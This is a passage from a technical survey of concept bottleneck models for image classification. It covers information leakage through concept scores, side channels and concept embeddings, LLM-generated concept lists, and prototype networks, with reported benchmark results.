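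One method penalizes the information a score contains beyond its concept, I(z; x | c), where z is the raw score, x the image and c the concept. The penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A weight, γ, sets the penalty's strength. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. In the throat example, the probabilities 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to raw scores of 2.2 and 4.6. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and as they get closer together, the noise hides the remaining difference.

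To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues omitted some known properties from the concept list. They then measured the share of the uncertainty about an omitted property that the concept scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts revealed.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary CBM | Leakage, strong constraint | Accuracy, ordinary CBM | Accuracy, strong constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
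| Shapes3D (objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In MPI3D, the label is the object's shape, and the listed concepts give little information about it. Two models that round their concept values reached only 24.2% accuracy, so the ordinary CBM's 99.9% came almost entirely from leakage. A weaker constraint left 10.7% leakage and 92.7% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, even the strong constraint removed almost no leakage and lowered accuracy by three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied data.

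They also compared hard models and found about as much leakage in them as in ordinary CBMs. But they measured leakage in the raw scores before rounding, which the label predictor in those models never receives, so this comparison does not show that rounding fails. γ is also hard to set, because in practice nobody has labels for the hidden properties. They suggest instead using measures of how well the scores match the concept labels, and these mostly tracked the leakage in their tests.

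Researchers disagree about how much accuracy to give up to reduce leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful when the concept list is incomplete.

### Why hard concepts can still leak

Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but the encoder still determines that bit's value. Suppose it gives the first species' white throats a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.90. The rounded values are then 0 for the first species and 1 for the second, so they carry 1 bit about the species, while the true concept carries none. This leak requires wrong concept predictions. Joint training with a small λ can reward such mistakes, whereas training the encoder only on concept labels does not. An encoder trained that way may still make mistakes that happen to correlate with the species, and a label predictor trained on its rounded outputs can learn to use them.

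A long list of concepts can also reveal the label without any mistakes. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish 1,024 kinds of input, whatever the values mean. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by cutting the space of digit images with random flat boundaries, then predicted whether a digit was odd or even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
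|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The networks in the hard column received the concepts' true values, so their results are not strictly leakage as defined above. The practical problem is the same, because high accuracy from hard concepts is not evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does call this leakage and attributes it to irrelevant concepts.

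Concept labels can also hide leakage. If a hard CBM infers a bird's features from its species when the photograph doesn't show them, every measure that uses CUB's species-level labels as the truth counts those predictions as correct. Detecting this leakage requires labels for what each photograph shows.

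## What to do when the concept list is incomplete

Leakage is hardest to avoid when the listed concepts cannot determine the label. For example, if a bird model's concepts cover only the chest, throat and eyebrow, two species that differ only in size have the same concept values. A label predictor that receives only these values can't distinguish the species, so training favors any extra information about them that the concept scores can carry.

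Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) assume that the input adds nothing about the label once the concepts are known. In terms of mutual information, I(Y; X | C) should be close to zero, where Y is the label, X the input and C the true concepts. A concept list is incomplete if it fails this condition.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy is lost when the concept list is incomplete, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. One list had eight concepts, such as "clothes", "shoes" and "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so these concepts don't distinguish them. A linear classifier given the true concept values identified 60% of the pictures, while an ordinary network identified 92.7%. With three more concepts, all about the season, the classifier reached 100%,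 again using true values.

An ordinary CBM with the eight concepts still reached 91.2% accuracy, far more than the concepts allow, so it must have leaked. Its accuracy fell to about 60% as simulated users corrected its concept predictions.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary CBMs on photographs with incomplete concept lists. Keeping a random quarter of the CUB concepts lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 56.5%. Keeping a tenth of the 85 attributes in AwA2, a set of animal photographs, lowered it from 87.5% to 76.3%. Models that cannot exploit leakage lose more. When Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of CUB concepts, independently trained CBMs lost the most accuracy when the list was short.

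Adding the missing concepts is the cleanest remedy, but it requires knowing what they are and labeling them in every training example. Most researchers have instead looked for ways to give the label predictor extra information.

### Extra units beside the concepts

A hybrid CBM adds unnamed units to the bottleneck. The concept loss trains the named units as usual, while only the label loss trains the unnamed ones, and the label predictor receives both. A residual bottleneck is similar, but it adds a score computed directly from the input to the score computed from the concepts. Makonnen and colleagues describe Havasi and colleagues' version as using a hard side channel.

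These designs recover the accuracy, but the usual training doesn't make the label predictor use the concepts. The unnamed units can encode the species by themselves, and correcting "striped chest" then has little effect on the prediction. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that their hybrid CBMs were accurate before any corrections, but after several corrections were less accurate than CBMs with no unnamed units.

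### Two vectors per concept

Their alternative, the concept embedding model (CEM), puts the extra information inside the concepts. For each concept i, the network computes two vectors from the input, ĉᵢ⁺ for "present" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "absent". A small scoring function reads both and outputs the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ·ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)·ĉᵢ⁻

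Suppose that, for one photograph, the "striped chest" concept has a "present" vector of (2, 1), an "absent" vector of (0, −1) and a predicted probability of 0.2. The mixture is 0.2 × (2, 1) + 0.8 × (0, −1) = (0.4, −0.6). If the birdwatcher corrects the concept to "present", the label predictor receives (2, 1) instead. For another striped bird, the "present" vector might be (2, 3), with the second entry reflecting the length of the bill. The label predictor still receives that information after the correction, whereas in an ordinary CBM it receives only a 1 for this concept for every bird corrected to "present".

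CEMs also train with random corrections, which replace each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time. When a probability is replaced, the label loss adjusts only the vector that applies to the photograph. Real corrections have much less effect on CEMs trained without random ones.

The 2025 comparison by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues included both designs. On CelebA, the third dataset, the models had to sort photographs of celebrities' faces into 256 classes using six concepts.

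| Model | CUB, a quarter of the concepts | AwA2, a tenth of the concepts | CelebA, six concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.4% | 89.3% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary CBM | 56.5% | 76.3% | 24.2% |
| Hybrid CBM | 72.1% | 89.4% | 35.4% |
| CEM | 74.4% | 90.1% | 34.9% |

CEMs thus match or beat an ordinary network even with a short list, but it is disputed whether their vectors are interpretable. The 2022 paper trained models on a quarter of the CUB concepts, then used a linear classifier to predict the other three quarters from the bottleneck. The classifier was 94.3% accurate with a CEM and 91.8% with a hybrid CBM, which the paper took as a sign that the CEM's representation is more interpretable. However, CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so any representation that reveals the species will predict the missing concepts. The CEM's vectors for "white wings" did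 place birds of the same species close together.

Almudévar and colleagues object that CEMs may be even less interpretable than ordinary CBMs, because richer vectors leave more room for leakage. A user sees only the probability that the wing is white, while the label predictor receives a vector that also contains information about the species.

### Measuring how much bypasses the concepts

Because the concept scores do not reveal how much a model relies on its side channel, researchers have begun to measure this directly. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, run each model twice, once normally and once with the side channel switched off. To switch it off, they replace its value with one that does not depend on the input, such as its average behaviour over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score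 is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree:

SIS = share of inputs x with y(x) = ȳ(x)

Here y(x) is the normal prediction and ȳ(x) is the prediction without the side channel. If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 0.6. For this example, the paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality it uses gives a wider interval of about 56% to 64%.

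Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when they did not need the side channel. For example, one task was to add two handwritten digits, and the concept list was complete because the concepts were the digits themselves. Debot and Marra then added a penalty to the training loss that grows as the two predictions diverge. With this penalty, models with a neural network as label predictor solved the addition task accurately from the concepts alone.

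Models with a linear label predictor were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. A simpler task shows why. Suppose the label is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts gives the right answer in every case. But if one unnamed unit encodes "the first without the second" and another encodes "the second without the first", a linear predictor only has to add them. Choosing a linear predictor because it is easy to read can therefore lead a model to rely on unnamed units, which are hard to interpret.

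The penalty can also have very little effect on accuracy. In a linear model that predicted whether a celebrity looked young, it shifted most of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy stayed close to 85%.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure the side channel's share of the credit instead. They use Shapley values to divide the model's predictive gain between the concepts (φ_c) and the side channel (φ_y), and define

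concept channel importance = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_y)

If the concepts contribute 0.5 and the side channel 0.4, the concepts' importance is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. To raise it, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off the whole side channel at random during training, and they recommend keeping the importance above 0.5. Debot and Marra tested the same technique and found that it raised their own score less than their own penalty did.

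On Fashion-MNIST with eight concepts, the model of Kalampalikis and colleagues reached 92.4% accuracy with a side channel and 57.1% without one. The side channel's output varied widely for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts cannot identify, but hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can identify. A developer could use this pattern to find the classes that need more concepts.

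An incomplete list also limits how independent of its side channel an accurate model can be. If a model is right 92% of the time with its side channel and at most 60% without it, the side channel must change at least 32% of its predictions, so its independence score cannot exceed 0.68. A low score is a fault only when the concepts alone could have given similar accuracy.

Debot and Marra point out that a model can rely heavily on both its concepts and its side channel. Such a model can improve when people correct its concepts, so improvement after corrections is not a substitute for these measures.

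### When the extra information goes bad

A side channel's output can become misleading when inputs look different from the training data, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. They added random black and white specks to test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With every concept corrected, an ordinary CBM reached 89.3% accuracy on both clean and noisy images, while a CEM reached 90.6% on clean images but only 75.3% on noisy ones.

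The ordinary CBM recovers because each correction replaces a noisy value with a constant. In a CEM, a correction only selects one of two vectors, both computed from the noisy image. This matters because a radiologist may still recognise a bone spur in a grainy X-ray that causes the network to make errors.

Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every input, and a residual part r, which depends on the input x:

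cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ))·rᵢ⁺(x)

The formula for the "absent" vector has the same form. H is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits, and it is usually higher for unfamiliar inputs. At a probability of 0.5 the entropy is 1, so the residual disappears. At 0.99 the entropy is 0.08, and 92% of the residual remains. MixCEM then mixes the two vectors as a CEM does.

Training also makes the fixed vectors useful by themselves, by adding a loss term for predicting the label from only these vectors and the true concepts, and by dropping residuals at random.

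On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM, reaching 74.5% with a quarter of the CUB concepts. When noise affected 5% of the pixels, it identified 29.7% of the birds before any corrections, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. On noisy AwA2 images with a tenth of the concepts, correcting all of those concepts raised MixCEM's accuracy from 16.7% to 83.7%. Correcting them all on clean images gave 98.0%, so on noisy images MixCEM still lost information that the listed concepts do not cover.

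Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also set a minimum standard that, after corrections, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, but not on CIFAR-10. Its protection also depends on the network being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, because the residual stays in place if the network is confidently wrong. An expert also cannot help if an image is too degraded for them to recognise the concepts.

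### Whether some leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that leakage is often necessary. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and designers cannot foresee every concept a task will need. A model without leakage will then be inaccurate. He proposes that developers control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, and defines a benign form of it.

The definition splits the representation of each concept into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. It sets two conditions:

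- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals R carry everything that the input reveals about the label beyond the listed concepts.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Here Ĉ₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ are the representations and true values of the other concepts. The part that a correction changes must add as much information about the label as the concept itself does.

If the concept list includes the striped chest but omits size, the residuals must encode size to satisfy sufficiency. Localisation fails if the residuals also encode the stripes, because after a birdwatcher corrects the chest concept, the label predictor still receives the uncorrected information through the residuals.

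To achieve sufficiency, he uses the training term that scores the predicted label after every concept has received its true value. With a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest value this term can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so the only way to lower the loss further is to put more of the information about Y that the concepts lack into the residuals. The derivation assumes localisation, but no term enforces it. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that it emerges anyway, because reading a concept from the unit that a correction sets is simpler than learning to encode it again elsewhere.

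He tested this on a hybrid CBM with 22 CUB concepts and 500 unnamed units. The model trained with the term responded to corrections, and it identified 73.3% of the birds before any corrections were made. An independently trained CBM, the nearly leak-free comparison, identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

He then compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its top five with the independent model, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.01. The results for corrections held on four more datasets. On one of these, with 717 kinds of scene and about 20 photographs of each, he had to switch off 75% of the residual units at random during training to keep them from memorising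 the photographs.

The overlap shows that the hybrid ranks the named concepts much as a leak-free model does, but it is only weak evidence of how much they matter overall. Many unnamed units with small weights can together outweigh five concepts. A weight's effect also depends on the value it multiplies, and the unnamed units, unlike the concept probabilities, can take values outside the range 0 to 1. The 26-point gain in accuracy must come largely from those units. Debot and Marra's independence score would test this more directly.

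The main objection to benign leakage is that users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from the displayed concepts. Almudévar and colleagues make this argument about leakage in general, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) makes it about side channels. Instead of adding unnamed units, Tapli and colleagues train the label predictor to imitate an opaque model's outputs. This can help the predictor use the concepts better, but it cannot supply information that the concepts lack unless the concepts' graded scores leak it.

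Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain its predictions either. He argues that both models give partial explanations, but the leaky one is much more accurate. He also notes that critics rarely define interpretability in a way that experiments can test.

The reply is right that an incomplete list cannot justify the correct label. But a leak-free model's answer follows entirely from the concepts it displays, so a birdwatcher can recompute the answer and see that the list does not separate two species. With the hybrid model, she cannot tell whether the concepts or the 500 other units decided the answer. The reply also describes the danger from unfamiliar inputs as a legitimate concern, but its two conditions do not rule that danger out.

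A developer who accepts a side channel could still show users the predictions made with and without it. The listed concepts are enough to produce the answer if the two predictions match. Otherwise, the user knows that information outside the list changed the answer.

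## Getting concepts from vision-language and language models instead of hand labels

Since 2023, many researchers have avoided hand labeling by using pretrained models to write the concept list and label the images. This lets them build a CBM for almost any image task, but often nobody has checked that a unit named "striped chest" detects striped chests.

### From class names to a bottleneck

A typical version has five steps:

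1. Give a language model the names of the classes and ask which visible features identify each one.
2. Remove class names, near-duplicates and features that a photograph cannot show.
3. Use CLIP to turn every image and every remaining phrase into vectors, and compute the cosine similarity of each pair. If the vector for a photograph is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "striped chest" is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.96.
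4. Train a new layer on an image network's activations to reproduce these scores.
5. Train a linear label predictor on the layer's outputs, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

The label-free CBM (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) follows these steps and works with any image network. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the other main designs differ. LaBo (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2023) skips step 4 and feeds CLIP's scores directly to its label predictor, so CLIP has to process every new image.

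The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) leaves a trained network unchanged and measures how far each activation extends along each concept's direction. The directions are CAVs made from example pictures or, if the network is CLIP, its vectors for phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. A residual variant adds a side channel, a second linear predictor that takes the activation directly as input.

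VLG-CBM, by Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), replaces CLIP's scores with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text. The detector draws a box around the region that matches a phrase, and the method discards weak matches. It can also add crops of the boxed regions to the training set, so that concept predictions depend less on the background.

Discover-then-Name, by Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), reverses the order by finding concepts before naming them. It trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP's activations, uses the dictionary entries as concepts, and names each one with the phrase whose CLIP vector is closest to it. Users therefore cannot choose the concepts in advance.

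*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to networks other than CLIP. Its method, M-CBM, trains an SAE on the activations of the network it will replace. GPT-4.1 names each SAE entry after seeing ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not. Because the name may be wrong, GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images for each name, and a new layer learns the concept from those labels instead of using the SAE entry itself. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet.

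### Searching for concepts during training

These methods fix the candidate list before they train the label predictor, so they cannot recover a concept that the list lacks. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, revise the list as they go. Their method, BC-LLM, starts with a few concepts from a language model and repeats these steps for each one:

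1. Remove the concept and split the training examples at random into two parts.
2. In one part, find the phrases that best predict what the remaining concepts leave unexplained, and have the language model propose a replacement from them.
3. Have the language model answer the proposed concept as a question for every example, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
4. Compute how probable the labels in the other part are with the new concept and with the old one. Accept the new concept with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, or always if the ratio is above 1.

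If a replacement concept makes the held-out labels a quarter as probable as before, the search accepts it 25% of the time. The language model receives only some of the labels, because giving it all of them would leave no data for checking its proposals, and giving it none would lead it to propose many irrelevant concepts. The final prediction averages over the models the search visited, and the share of those models that contain a concept measures confidence in that concept. Feng and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions, the search converges to the best concepts as the data grow, even if the language model's suggestions are poor.

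A test of BC-LLM used clinical notes and an outcome computed from five facts about each patient, such as smoking and unemployment. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model that received the five true concepts.

They also worked with a hospital whose existing model used laboratory results and similar data to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted. Adding four concepts from the patients' notes raised the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.64, but the 95% confidence interval on the 500 test patients ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain could be chance. Four clinicians rated how predictive the concepts were on a scale from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while the other methods' concepts and the old model's main features each averaged 2.1 or less. One of BC-LLM's concepts was whether staff had scheduled follow-up appointments, which a hospital can act on.

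### Accuracy and the number of concepts per decision

A CBM with a long concept list can match an ordinary network for reasons unrelated to its concepts. Suppose a network's last activation has 512 entries and the concept layer computes at least 512 different weighted sums of them. A linear label predictor can then usually recover the original entries from the sums and do whatever the ordinary classifier did. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which about half as many concepts as entries were enough. Limiting each decision to a few concepts makes this harder, so accuracy depends more on what the concepts reveal.

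They therefore compare models at the same Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. NCC is the smallest number of concepts that together supply at least 95% of the total contribution, averaged over images and classes. If the contributions are 3, 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 5. The largest three add up to 4.8, or 96%, so the count is 3.

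An earlier measure, from VLG-CBM, counts the non-zero weights per class. With three classes and five weights each, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts, even if different pictures of the same class need different ones.

Each cell below gives accuracy at an NCC of 5, followed by the average over six settings from 5 to 30.

| Model | CUB birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (no concepts) | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
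| M-CBM | 73.7% / 74.2% | 72.8% / 75.5% | 72.2% / 73.6% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% / 72.3% | 64.6% / 72.6% | Too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% / 71.1% | 61.4% / 67.6% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% / 66.2% | 43.9% / 56.1% | 60.2% / 70.0% |

On the bird photographs, the label-free CBM scores 16 points below M-CBM with five concepts per decision, but only 3 points below on average over the six settings. Discover-then-Name runs on CLIP, so the ordinary network in the first row is not an exact baseline for it. With five concepts, M-CBM is 3 to 7 points less accurate than the ordinary network, and De Santis acknowledges in MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) that opaque models are still more accurate.

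BC-LLM did slightly better than an ordinary network on easier bird tasks. Feng and colleagues split CUB into 37 tasks, each covering the species of one family, and did not tell the language model that the labels were birds. With 4 to 10 concepts per task, BC-LLM's accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 66.4% for a ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer and 65.8% for a CBM built from CUB's hand-made attributes. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the ResNet-50 had few photographs to learn from.

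Many comparisons omit the number of concepts per decision. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs on CUB using CLIP's image features, but does not give these counts. The post-hoc CBM reached 56.2%, its residual variant 57.7%, the label-free CBM 79.0% and LaBo 82.0%. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier on CLIP's activations, reached 85.5%, and the paper's own model reached 89.1%. Without the counts, readers cannot tell how much accuracy each model would keep if its explanations were short enough to read. The paper's model also trains an attention module that the linear probe lacks, so its lead does not show that a bottleneck can be added without losing accuracy.

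### Random words that work as well as real concepts

A simple way to test whether a model depends on the meaning of its concepts is to replace them with random words and retrain it. According to De Santis and colleagues, Yan and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that accuracy could be similar.

Tapli and colleagues reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random letter strings as concepts, and again using terms from Roman law. They attribute this to the design of many recent CBMs, in which the concept layer and the label predictor are both linear. If f(x) is the activation, W₁ the concept layer's weights and W₂ the label predictor's, the class scores are W₂W₁f(x). Since W₂W₁ is a single matrix, the model is equivalent to one linear classifier on the activation. Their random list also had 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 entries of the ResNet-50 activation, so the bottleneck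 did not reduce the activation's dimension.

They address this by adding a non-linear step inside the concept layer. Using random strings as concepts then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, to about 60%, still well above the 1% expected from guessing. The concept list therefore matters, but the model does not depend only on its meaning. The change also lowers accuracy. The non-linear CBM reached 82.3%, or 85.5% when trained to imitate a linear probe, compared with 91.3% for the probe itself. Tapli and colleagues do not report how many concepts each decision used.

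They also propose a test to run before training. For each image, it takes the 100 concepts with the highest similarity scores, turns the scores into probabilities and computes their entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. The maximum is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.61.

| Concept list | 100 ImageNet classes | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 4.31 |
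| Roman law terms | 4.50 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 |

The test clearly separates good lists from bad ones on ImageNet but only narrowly on birds, where the relevant list was CUB's own attributes. The values also depend on the vision-language model, so no single threshold works for all models.

Limiting the number of concepts per decision does not catch every failure. In the original VLG-CBM, the language model lists concepts for each class, and the detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes it was listed for. A concept marked present only in one class's images is nearly the same as the class label. De Santis and colleagues replaced the CUB concepts with random words, and the model still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy with only about 1.5 concepts per decision. When they had the detector check every concept on every image, accuracy fell for both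 real concepts and random words. They used this modified version in their comparison. M-CBM with real concepts beat its random-word version at 3 to 5 concepts per decision, but the two were similar at 10 or more.

An experiment by Zhong and colleagues also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the concepts. They trained their model with and without a loss that raises the scores of the concepts listed for an image's class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.5% with the loss and 98.4% without it. GPT-4o judged that 90% of the highest-scoring concepts fitted the image when the model was trained with the loss, but only 10% when it was trained without it. Even the 90% figure doesn't prove that the model detects the concepts in the image, because a model can score well by recognising the class and activating the concepts listed for it.

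### Comparing generated labels with expert labels

Debole and colleagues compared labels from three pretrained models with existing expert labels. They gave every model the experts' concept list, so any difference came from the labelling. Precision is the share of a model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the experts' labels that the model recovers.

| Labelling model (precision / recall) | Drawn 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | CUB birds |
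|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA, which answers questions about images | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results are for colours and simple shapes, which surely appeared in these models' training data. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures are too unlike the photographs the models were trained on. The detector's result on birds may overstate its accuracy, because VLG-CBM's detector looks only for concepts listed for the bird's species, and CUB's reference labels are also species-level. Newer models may label better, at a higher cost.

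Poor labels do not necessarily make the final predictions worse. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label-free CBM predicted bird species almost as well as a CBM trained on all the expert labels, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.67 and 0.69. But its concept predictions had an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.97 for the other model. The 2025 comparison gives much lower concept scores for some of the same models, so the AUC gap is more reliable than the exact values.

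### Repairing a list with a few hand labels

*Concepts Worth Having* also tests a compromise, VH-CBM, in which people label the concepts on a few images and the method extends those labels to the rest. For each concept, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from nearby examples and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Images are nearby if CLIP or DINO, another pretrained image model, gives them similar vectors. The similarity between two images falls with the distance d between their vectors as exp(−d²/2ρ²), where ρ is a learned scale. Similarity is 0.61 at a distance of ρ and 0.01 at 3ρ, so labels have little influence on images unlike the labeled ones.

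Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The table gives the average F1 score of the concept predictions.

| Model | Drawn 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM, no hand labels | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM, no hand labels | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
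| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labelled images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary CBM, all images labelled | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The method's uncertainty estimates were also far more accurate than those of the other models, so they can be used to choose which concepts to label next. A simple linear classifier on the same DINO vectors did about as well on the faces and a set of skin lesions, so the Gaussian process is not always needed. The bird result probably benefits from the species-level labels again, since the concept labels for one song sparrow are correct for all the others.

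### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

A shorter list of concepts is easier to check. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer and colleagues build the list in rounds, starting with a large SAE dictionary and an opaque "teacher" classifier trained on the same network. In each round, they find the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. From the dictionary entries active in those parts, they add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference. On a set of ten easily distinguished classes, for example, they added a toothed chain in round 11, which helped the model recognise chainsaws.

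That set needed 34 concepts in total, ten dog breeds needed 37, and 102 kinds of flower needed 166. Accuracy ranged from 1.8 points below the teacher's to 1.1 points above it. Seven types of skin lesion needed 447 concepts, and accuracy was 2.2 points below that of an already weak teacher.

Individual decisions use only part of the concept list. During training, the method cuts the list off at a random point, so the label predictor learns to work with only the first few concepts. In use, it adds concepts in order until the model is confident enough. The model needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a gorilla photograph and 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear.

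*AnyBottle* selects concepts by how well they agree with the teacher, so it copies the teacher's mistakes. It also cannot choose a concept that the SAE dictionary lacks.

### What to check before trusting a generated list

Someone who builds a CBM this way can run most of these checks in the following order:

1. **Read the list with somebody who knows the task.** For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found generated concepts such as "warm to the touch", which no image can show, and "medical report", which was not in the data.
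2. **Find out whether the labelling step uses the class.** If the labelling model checks a concept only in images of certain classes, the concept may simply be a renamed class.
3. **Label a few hundred images by hand and compare concept by concept.** An average can hide a useless concept, and the same labels can later serve to repair the model.
4. **Test each concept on new images.** On birds, the modified VLG-CBM predicted its own generated labels with an average AUC of 0.62, and its worst tenth of concepts averaged 0.46. M-CBM scored 0.90 and 0.79. A high score shows only that the layer can learn the labels, which may themselves be wrong.
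5. **Retrain with random words.** Use a list of the same length and the same number of concepts per decision. If accuracy barely falls, it is not evidence that the real concepts matter.
6. **Change a concept and recompute the answer.** M-CBM misclassified one skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero gave the right answer. If corrections like this rarely change the answer, the displayed concepts are probably not what decides it.

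## Prototype networks, additive models and other interpretable designs

Several other designs make part of a network readable without a concept bottleneck. Prototype networks compare an input image with pieces of training images, and self-explaining networks learn their own unnamed concepts and a weight for each. Neural additive models learn one curve per input feature. Concept whitening uses named concepts, but gives each one an axis inside an otherwise ordinary network.

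### Classifying by resemblance to training images

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed to give explanations such as "this head looks like that head". It needs species labels but no concept labels. A standard image network turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid with one activation vector per position. ProtoPNet also stores ten vectors for each species, called prototypes. It finds the grid position closest to each prototype and turns the squared distance d² into a similarity:

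similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match gives a similarity of 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4 and a squared distance of 4 gives 0.22. The score for a species is a weighted sum of the similarities.

Training has three stages:

1. **Learn the network and the prototypes together.** The last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other species. One extra loss term pulls some part of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes all parts away from the prototypes of other species.
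2. **Replace each prototype with the nearest activation from a training photograph of its species.** Every prototype now has a picture.
3. **Adjust the last layer only.** A penalty pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, so a species seldom scores highly just because the bird does not resemble other species.

Stage 2 changes the prototypes, so it could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct species leads by enough. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is at least 2 × 10 × log 2, or 13.9 points, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

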